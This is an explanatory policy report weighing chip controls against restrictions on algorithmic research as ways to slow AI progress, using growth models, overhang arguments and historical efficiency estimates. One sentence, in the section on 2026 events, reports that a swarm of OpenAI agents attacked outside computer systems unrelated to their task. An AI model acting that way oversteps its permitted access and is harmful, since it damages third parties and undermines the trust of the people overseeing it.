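# Controlling Existing AI Chips or Restricting Algorithmic Research: Which Is Needed to Slow AI Progress

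## The two ways to slow AI progress, and why they may depend on each other

Artificial intelligence systems improve mainly because developers use more computing power and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. To slow AI progress, a government could limit the specialised chips that do the computing, restrict research into better methods, or do both. Chips look much easier to control because they are physical objects that use a great deal of electricity and come from a handful of suppliers, whereas a new training method can be sent by email or remembered by an employee who changes jobs. Nobody has settled whether controlling chips would be enough. The answer depends on the extent to which better methods require large numbers of chips, and on how quickly better methods would make a limit on chips irrelevant.

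### Compute, and the chips that supply it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and *training* is the process that sets them. In pretraining, the long first stage, computers repeatedly adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence, which later techniques mostly harness. Developers then refine the model in post-training. Using the finished model is called *inference*, and every answer also takes computation. Training and inference mostly use the same chips, so a company can move chips from serving customers to research.

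Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which Heim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 was still a leading model, estimates that training compute for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. It also gives 10²⁶ operations as an example of a training threshold, a legal limit or trigger that applies to a single training run.

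Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit is crude because memory and networking also matter. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

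Proposals to control chips can target *new supply* or the *installed stock*, the chips that already exist and can run. A ban on chip sales or on building data centres cuts off new supply but doesn't affect the installed stock. Suppose the world had ten million H100-equivalents on the day sales stopped. Over the following year, those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations, enough for more than a thousand training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that had been using a tenth of its chips for research compute (experiments, data generation and training, as opposed to serving customers) could raise that share to half, giving it five times as much research compute without buying any chips. The stock shrinks only as chips fail or earn less than their electricity costs.

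Halting new supply stops growth in the total number of chips, but may leave the leading developers with plenty of chips to keep making progress for some time. Slowing progress quickly by controlling chips would require measures that cover those already installed, such as an inventory, monitoring, limits on use, or switching machines off. Heim and colleagues give four reasons why compute is governable: large clusters are detectable, states can deny people access to physical goods, chips are easy to count, and very few firms can make advanced ones. The small number of manufacturers helps far more with controlling future chips than with controlling chips that thousands of buyers already own.

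### What counts as algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less. It has many sources. A new architecture changes how the model arranges its calculations, for example by passing each word through only a fraction of the parameters. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, reaches the same result in fewer steps. Careful data selection removes text that teaches the model little. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

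Methods can also improve how a finished model uses compute at inference. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. This technique is algorithmic, but it still depends on chips to run the extra steps.

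These later-stage methods account for a surprisingly large share of recent progress. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi notes that perplexity hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, but acknowledges that a change in how OpenAI splits text into pieces may distort the comparison.

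Researchers measure the combined effect of chips and methods as *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later has four times the physical compute and methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times the earlier figure, or 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The methods alone account for a *compute-equivalent gain* of three, meaning the developer would have needed three times the compute to do as well with the old methods.

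At these invented rates, either freeze would roughly halve the pace of progress but not stop it. Freezing physical compute would leave growth at a factor of three a year, so the twelvefold gain would take a little over two years instead of one. Freezing methods would leave growth at a factor of four a year, so the same gain would take a little under two years.

But the arithmetic assumes that the two factors grow independently, and they may not. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so a freeze on chips could also slow algorithmic progress. Some efficiency gains are *scale-dependent*, meaning they grow with the size of the training run and are small or absent in small runs, so a developer stuck at a fixed scale would miss them. Both effects make chip control stronger than the simple multiplication suggests. However, better methods weaken chip limits by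 reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed limit in FLOP or chips permits more capability every year.

Chip limits also have to be deep to slow AI progress much, because capability rises far less than proportionally with compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so laboratories that gave up a large share of their chips would lose less ground than one might expect. If a step took ten times the compute, a laboratory that lost half its chips would fall back by about three-tenths of a step.

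Ivanov's recent *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast models improve when pretraining quality is held fixed. It compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that started from equally good pretraining. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this carries over to the leading companies, a cap on pretraining quality could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, with good reason, because the developers in the sample were free to improve their pretraining, while developers under a cap would put all their effort into other improvements. Pretraining quality also depends on both chips and methods, so the estimate doesn't show what a freeze on chips alone would do.

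### Three goals that need different measures

People who favour a slowdown want different things from it, and a measure that serves one purpose can be useless for another.

The most modest aim is to slow the leading developers by a few years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hopes for "an extra year or two" to make models safe before they reach critical levels of capability. The relevant developers are few, and they use the largest clusters in the world. A restriction that has gaps can still work, provided that nobody outside it can catch up in that time. The main technical worry is *overhang*, unused potential that builds up while one input is restricted and the others improve. If researchers keep finding better methods during a freeze on large training runs, developers can apply them all at once when the freeze ends,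 which cancels part of the delay.

The rate at which methods improve while compute is frozen hardly matters for a short delay, but it largely determines whether a halt can last for decades, because small annual gains compound. Suppose methods became twice as efficient every year. After two years, a limit on compute would have loosened by a factor of four, which a regulator could correct. After twenty years, it would have loosened by a factor of about a million, and a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁰, which one H100 could perform in three days. If the freeze on chips slowed research so much that efficiency doubled only once a decade, the factor after twenty years would be four.

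A further aim is to keep a known dangerous capability, such as skilled help with engineering a virus, out of many hands. A policy could halt progress at the frontier and still fail at this, because the aim depends on *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Heim and colleagues make the same distinction between relative and absolute capability. As long as larger training runs keep improving models, the most capable ones will probably stay with a few developers whom governments can reach through their chips, but any fixed level of capability takes less and less compute to reach, so it spreads. Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. Followers also don't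 have to repeat the research. ChinaTalk describes how laboratories a few months behind can adopt efficiency gains that the leaders have already proven, learning of them from blog posts, stolen secrets or talk at parties. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody has to train anything. Security at the laboratories and restraint in publishing therefore do more for this aim than a limit on very large clusters.

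### The main positions

Some argue that controlling chips is enough, because research into better methods needs chips for its experiments and would be very slow without them. Others argue that a lasting slowdown must also restrict research, because better methods will eventually make any limit on chips obsolete. Still others think that no state could restrict research effectively, which leaves chips as the only practical target.

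These views are partly compatible. Heim and colleagues think algorithms are much harder to restrict than hardware, but they also expect better algorithms to weaken hardware controls over time. If both points are right, chip controls delay AI progress, and the question is for how long. The case that controlling chips is enough may also be changing in strength, because AI systems now do part of the research. These systems run on chips, so a chip shortage would reduce the supply of research labour as well as the number of experiments. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, think compute bottlenecks or diminishing returns could hold progress to its current rate even as automation spreads, but they expect a dramatic acceleration to become more likely as companies approach full automation.

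### Why the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI development date back to at least a 2023 open letter. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI developers signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Fist and Khan read it, the signatories believe that their employers are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the world should have the option of slowing down.

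Amodei's essay took the same position in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with its task. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

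Two companies have also held back their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called this substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is short given Anthropic's pace. The same article reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

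Neither pause permanently took any chips out of service or stopped the search for better methods. A smaller measure at Anthropic came closer to restricting research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that for 14 days after training a new model, the company will not use it for research into the capabilities of the next one. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

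The US government has so far refused to slow AI progress. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected the idea within two days of Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. According to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), he sees AI leadership as a contest with China, and he and his allies dismiss the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. At the end of September he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that an independent committee to review compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, and that Trump still said no one can put a brake on AI.

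Congress may act first. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, safety legislation became more likely after sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections. The article also reported that lawmakers were negotiating whether to include three bills on advanced technology exports, which Amodei supports, in a defence bill due before the end of 2026. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Because all three deal with exports, they would not restrict the chips already running in American data centres or the research that American laboratories do on them.

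## What growth models predict when chips or algorithms are frozen

Growth models use assumptions about how compute and methods produce AI progress to predict what happens when one of them is frozen. In the simplest model, the two improve independently, and the choice between controlling chips and restricting research depends on how fast methods improve. Models in which researchers need chips to find better methods predict a much larger effect from chip controls, although it takes time to appear.

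### If chips and methods improve independently

Because effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, logarithms turn its growth into a sum that shows how much each input contributes:

growth in effective compute = ln(yearly growth factor of compute) + ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency)

Suppose developers use five times as much training compute every year and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 1.61 and 1.10, so algorithms account for 1.10 of the total 2.71, or 41%. Freezing algorithms would therefore remove 41% of the growth, and freezing compute the other 59%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the actual factors at 4.5 and about 3, which gives almost the same split.

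The split is very sensitive to the rate at which methods improve, and historical statistics and training experiments support rates as far apart as these:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth lost by freezing algorithms | Growth lost by freezing compute | Time that a former year's progress takes under a compute freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41% | 59% | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 53% | 47% | 1.9 years |
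| 1.09× | 5% | 95% | almost 20 years |

If the bottom row is right, a year's progress would take two decades under a compute freeze, so there is little reason to restrict research. If the gain is sixfold, the same freeze would slow progress by less than half.

### When better methods need chips

The table treats the efficiency rate as a fact of nature that carries on whatever happens to chips, even though researchers need chips for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, adapt a standard economic model of innovation to capture this. With research labour included, their equation is:

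dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

Here A is the efficiency of methods and dA/dt is how quickly it rises. E is the compute developers use for experiments, L is research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to compute, λ sets how much discovery speeds up when research effort rises, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

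Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ ÷ A^β

Research effort is on top and past achievement is underneath. Every improvement makes the bottom of the fraction larger, so methods keep improving at a steady percentage only if effort grows fast enough to compensate. The steady rate is:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]

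If compute for experiments stops growing, the first term in the brackets disappears. If labour stops growing too, the steady rate is zero. Researchers would still make discoveries, but each would bring a smaller percentage gain than the last.

An example shows how a freeze can make a modest difference to methods in its first year and a very large one by its fifth. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, a ratio close to published estimates, and the efficiency of methods is tripling every year when experiments and labour stop growing. Under the equation, efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount each year, about 1.1 times its starting level, so its percentage growth rate halves in about eleven months. Methods are 2.1 times as efficient as at the start after one year, against 3 times on the old trend, and 6.5 times as efficient after five years, against 243 times.

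Halting chip sales doesn't immediately freeze research compute, however. Suppose a company moves enough chips from customers to experiments to have five times as much compute for research. If compute is the only input, its methods would become 6.5 times as efficient within a year and stay ahead of the old trend for more than two years. If labour has about two-thirds of the weight, as in one estimate for OpenAI, five times the compute raises research effort only 1.7-fold, and methods fall behind the old trend within the first year. In the model, a freeze on new supply therefore takes between one and two and a half years to slow algorithmic progress, unless something also stops developers from moving chips this way.

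### A forecast of what slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues used a version of this equation that omits labour to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

This model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, and that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. Given that the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon, and if compute stops growing, the time horizon eventually does too. In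 the independent model, by contrast, freezing compute removed only 59% of the growth when methods improved threefold a year.

Adding labour back changes the result only slightly. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Because the formula is linear, freezing compute completely without affecting hiring would cut growth in the time horizon by about 90%.

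Two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a test of one part of the growth model. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so differences in their performance mostly reflect compute. The theory implies that a given percentage increase in compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points for each family should then lie on straight lines with the same slope. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The figure rose to 95% after correcting for the Llama models all being trained on the same amount of text. At the estimated slope, doubling compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

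This is a reasonable fit, but the evidence is thin. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and their direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The lines also flatten somewhat at the top. More importantly, the test covers only how compute affects capability when methods are fixed. The case for relying on chip controls also depends on the claim that slower growth in experimental compute would slow the discovery of better methods, which this doesn't test.

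The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On these projections, agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

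These delays come from slower growth, with OpenAI still buying more compute every year. Under the same assumptions, a freeze would cause longer delays. But the assumption of a constant trend looks weaker now, because METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in a year. AI systems that help with research are a likely reason.

### When AI systems do the research

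Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only constraint on research, which rules out AI systems continuing to speed up progress on a fixed number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its models around that possibility. In its baseline model, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together produce AI capabilities, and AI systems work alongside human researchers to improve algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms therefore produce more capable systems, which find still better algorithms, without any additional chips.

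Whether the loop can keep accelerating depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. With compute fixed, algorithmic progress keeps speeding up if:

(elasticity of discovery to existing methods) + (elasticity of discovery to capabilities × elasticity of capabilities to methods) > 1

If the sum is above one, freezing chips doesn't stop algorithmic progress and may slow it only briefly. If the sum is below one, progress on fixed chips gradually slows to a stop, as in the earlier example.

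Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as three factors whose product must exceed one. They set the return to research at about 1, because methods and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. They put the response of capabilities to better methods at about 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third factor, how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, is largely unknown. For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

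Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, at the end of a period in which its models gained about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point has been rising. At 9%, the product is about 0.6. Progress on fixed chips would still slow, but less than if people did all the research. In the example above, methods would become about 17 times as efficient over five years instead of 6.5 times.

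This result only weakly supports the view that controlling chips is enough. The calculation depends on a self-reported productivity figure, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gave roughly even odds that such a loop would drive accelerating progress.

The loop could also weaken as one of its inputs runs short. Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks:

- human labour, if AI agents can do only part of the research process, for instance because they lack taste in choosing problems;
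- compute for experiments;
- compute for running the AI agents themselves;
- high-quality data;
- compute for training the next model.

Three of the five are uses of the same chips, so a freeze on chips would limit all three. Developers could ease one shortage only by worsening another. Some evidence suggests that running more agents soon stops helping. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and the agents' results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, whereas spending on human researchers kept improving results for longer.

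Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve at most twofold. If training depends on two processes but AI speeds up only one, the other soon limits the overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, so a burst of progress just after a freeze wouldn't show that progress could continue indefinitely without new chips.

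### If methods pay off only at scale

All of these models let better methods raise capability at any scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress, because the most important innovations help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme model, in which C is capability and T is training compute:

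C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T = 10 and A = 4, in arbitrary units, capability is 4 × 10 = 40. Better methods raise A, and capability reaches 100 when A reaches 10. Further improvements have no effect, because the training runs are too small to exploit them. With compute frozen, capability cannot exceed T², however good the research.

If this model were right, freezing compute would be enough to halt progress, and restricting research would add little. But the model also implies that capability could jump when the freeze ends. If A has risen to 20 or more during the freeze, doubling T from 10 to 20 raises capability from 100 to 400, whereas doubling compute in the usual model only doubles capability.

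Cunningham and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on the stagnation result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing and large runs brought the most reward. Under a lasting limit on compute, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Past experience could therefore overstate how much a freeze on compute would slow progress, and the model does not estimate by how much.

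### How a fixed threshold wears away

The faster methods improve, the faster a fixed training threshold loses its effect. If methods improve threefold each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 next year and about 41 after five years (10,000 ÷ 3⁵), assuming that training takes equally long. After the same five years, the model would need only one or two chips with a sixfold yearly gain, but about 6,500 with a 1.09-fold gain.

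In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identifies two problems this erosion would cause for a regime that bans training above a compute threshold and gathers large clusters into monitored data centres. First, developers using the monitored clusters could eventually train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows. Second, small, unmonitored clusters would become sufficient to train the same model. Regulators could address the first problem by lowering the threshold, but the second would require them to find and supervise ever more machines in more places. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

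He cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The number of chips needed would fall from 10,000 to one in a little over eight years at the lower rate, and in a little over two at the higher. He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The case for this is strong when the only limit is a training threshold, and weaker when research compute is limited too. The estimates Barnett cites come from years when developers' research compute was growing very quickly. If all research inputs stopped growing, the requirement under the simple production function would be roughly 1,500 chips after five years instead of 41, or about 600 with help from AI at the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimate. A training threshold doesn't freeze those inputs, because developers could still buy chips and run as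 many experiments as they liked below the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also argues that such a limit would not pause AI development, even if it were set below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

Scale-dependent methods would limit how far algorithmic progress could reduce the compute needed for a given capability. In the extreme model, a capability of 100 takes 25 units of compute when A is 4. No improvement in methods can bring that below 10 units, because smaller runs don't benefit from the better methods. The real-world minimum matters a great deal for a halt lasting decades, but hardly at all for a delay of a year or two.

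### Overhang, and whether a slowdown would cancel itself

Some people object to pauses because lost progress is recovered quickly afterwards. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes a six-month pause on training above a certain level of capability. During the pause, manufacturers make better chips and researchers find better methods. When it ends, the same money buys a larger and more efficient training run, and the prospect of a bigger jump in capability attracts more money. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause, although it doesn't recover everything that was lost. If the most dangerous capabilities emerge during this faster period, society has less time to deal with them than if nobody had paused.

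The same build-up makes a long restriction harder to enforce while it is in force. More countries and companies can afford to exceed the limit, and the reward for cheating grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreement between a leader and a follower. In that model, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months after both sides have complied for two years. Finke adds that if developers are confident an agreement will expire on a fixed date, they can spend the period just before it preparing to expand.

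The size of the overhang depends on what the policy freezes. At the earlier rates of fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency, two years of limiting only training runs would leave developers with 25 times the compute and methods 9 times as efficient, a potential 225-fold jump in effective compute. Freezing research while chip production continued would leave only the 25-fold increase in hardware. Freezing chips would create the smallest overhang, with no stock of unused hardware and methods about 3 to 9 times as efficient, depending on how much the chip shortage had slowed research.

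In reply to the overhang argument, felipecalerof says hardware wouldn't keep improving at its old rate through a long slowdown. Chipmakers get better partly by making more chips, and large volumes bring down costs. If slower AI progress reduced demand for chips, hardware progress would slow too. The effect would be small in a six-month pause but could be large under a five-year limit. Developers are also already short of compute, which leaves less room for unused chips to accumulate. Felipecalerof isn't confident in either point, and the reply is strongest when a policy reduces demand for chips. If a policy limited training but let companies keep selling existing AI services, demand could stay high, and the chips bought in the meantime would be available for training when the limit ended.

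Even a fast catch-up isn't necessarily harmful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its compute keeps growing. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the laboratory's accumulated exposure to risk during the pause, but subtracts 0.201 afterward because the laboratory passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The result would weaken or reverse if the danger rose more than proportionally with the speed of progress, as people who worry about overhang tend to believe.

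### What growth models cannot show

No leading developer has been through a long freeze on compute, so all of these models extrapolate beyond their data. From 2019 to 2025, compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency all rose together, and the smooth curves would look much the same whether experiments or clever people drove algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues infer causation from this correlation by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to that progress, and more years of the same trends wouldn't show whether the assumption is right.

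A growth model's predictions depend as much on the form of its production function as on its parameter values. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two forms to data from AI companies. Labour could easily replace compute when the input was total research compute, but could hardly replace it when the input was the number of experiments near the frontier scale. A large increase in AI researchers could therefore largely make up for a shortage of chips under the first form, but would barely help under the second.

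Even the efficiency rate in the opening table is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues use their own framework to estimate a rate of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. With compute growing fivefold a year, improved methods could account for anywhere from 30% to 70% of growth in effective compute.

Effective compute also does not measure danger. Cunningham and colleagues show that capabilities useful for improving algorithms could accelerate while the broader capabilities that affect the economy do not. A freeze could therefore slow average progress but barely affect progress in coding or cyberattack, or do the reverse. The models assume that the freeze is fully enforced, leaving out hidden data centres, chips relabelled as serving customers and researchers who move abroad. They therefore estimate the effect of perfect control over an input but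 do not address whether any government could achieve such control.

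## Historical statistics on how much algorithms have contributed

Growth models require an estimate of how quickly methods improve, and most available estimates come from historical statistics. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they collect data on past models, estimate how much of the improvement extra compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better methods. Their central estimates range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year. Poor data explain some of this spread, but the studies also measure different things, so an estimate that matters for one kind of slowdown can be irrelevant to another.

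### Measuring what compute doesn't explain

Economists measure productivity growth in a similar way. If a country's output grows by 4% in a year, and additional workers and machines account for 2.5 percentage points, they attribute the remaining 1.5 points, called the residual, to productivity. The residual contains everything they left out or measured badly, so treating it as technological progress is an interpretation.

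For AI, capability is the output and training compute is the main input:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability and F is training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises with a given percentage increase in compute, and b is everything else, which researchers interpret as the quality of methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute, and this factor is the yearly gain in efficiency.

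"Everything else" includes new architectures and optimisers, but also cleaner training data, text written by stronger models, and training on questions that resemble the benchmark. It also includes errors in estimating a model's compute.

### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers only pretraining. It uses more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, all measuring how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia or an older collection called the Penn Treebank.

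Their equation is a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. They added a term that makes each parameter and each word of text count for more every year:

effective parameters = actual parameters × e^(yearly rate × years)

Training data has an equivalent term with its own rate. Because compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, the two rates add up to a rate for compute. The team tried about 90 versions of the model and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

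This interval is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for the chance that the preferred version is wrong. When the team pooled its ten best versions, the interval for the halving time widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to progress of 1.6-fold to 256-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that after an update to the data the interval was 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, and the central estimate was still about threefold a year.

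The team divided the credit between compute and methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. The credit each improvement gets depends on which comes first, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. Suppose an old model has an error of 100 and a new one has an error of 40. More compute alone would have cut the error to 50, and better methods alone to 80. If compute comes first, it gets credit for 50 points and methods get the last 10. If methods come first, they get 20 points and compute gets 40. The average is 45 points for compute and 15 for methods, so compute receives 75% of the credit.

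Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made this calculation for twelve pairs of older and newer models. Larger models and more data accounted for between 60% and 95% of the gains, and better methods accounted for the rest. Scaling accounted for 81% of the gain from a 2012 network of an older design to GPT-3, and 95% of the gain from a 2018 model to GPT-2. The share from better methods shrank over time, probably because developers were increasing compute much faster. The rate at which methods improved did not fall and may have risen slightly. Methods can therefore improve quickly while accounting for a small share of gains, and that share doesn't show how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing.

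The study also estimated that the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind nearly all current language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). This equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress, or about a fifth of the total over nine years. An earlier comparison on English-to-French translation found a 61-fold gain over a 2014 design, so the gain depends heavily on the task.

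The measured contribution of algorithms also depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare models. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes this problem in image recognition, where an earlier study had found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012. If the target is easy, early models can reach it with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. If the target is hard, early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

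### Why the data can't easily separate compute from methods

The main weakness of the residual approach is that compute grew as methods improved. A typical model from 2023 had both more compute and better methods than one from 2019. If the two always advance together, many combinations of slope and residual fit the data equally well.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed a measure of capability that covers several years, because leading models soon score close to the maximum on most benchmarks. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and rated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, old models can be compared with new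 ones even when the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was rated 1.60, and GPT-5 was rated 2.65.

The team then estimated the slope k from three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models, because models within a generation should differ mostly in compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' test on Llama and Qwen models. The slope averaged 0.168. With that slope, the residual among leading models rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

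This result is very sensitive to the slope. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units a year while compute grows fivefold. With a slope of 0.20, the estimate from Llama 2, compute accounts for 0.32 units (0.20 × ln 5) and methods for the other 0.23, equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency. With a slope of 0.12, the estimate from Llama 3.1, compute accounts for only 0.19 units and methods for 0.36, equivalent to a twentyfold gain. When the slope is flatter, methods account for more of the improvement, and matching each unit of it would take more compute.

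The sixfold estimate thus depends on a slope drawn from just twelve models. Across the three generations, the possible rates run from no gain at all to 50-fold a year. Other ways of analysing much the same data give very different central estimates:

| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from three Llama generations | 6× | 1–50× |
| Slope from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
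| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2–400× |

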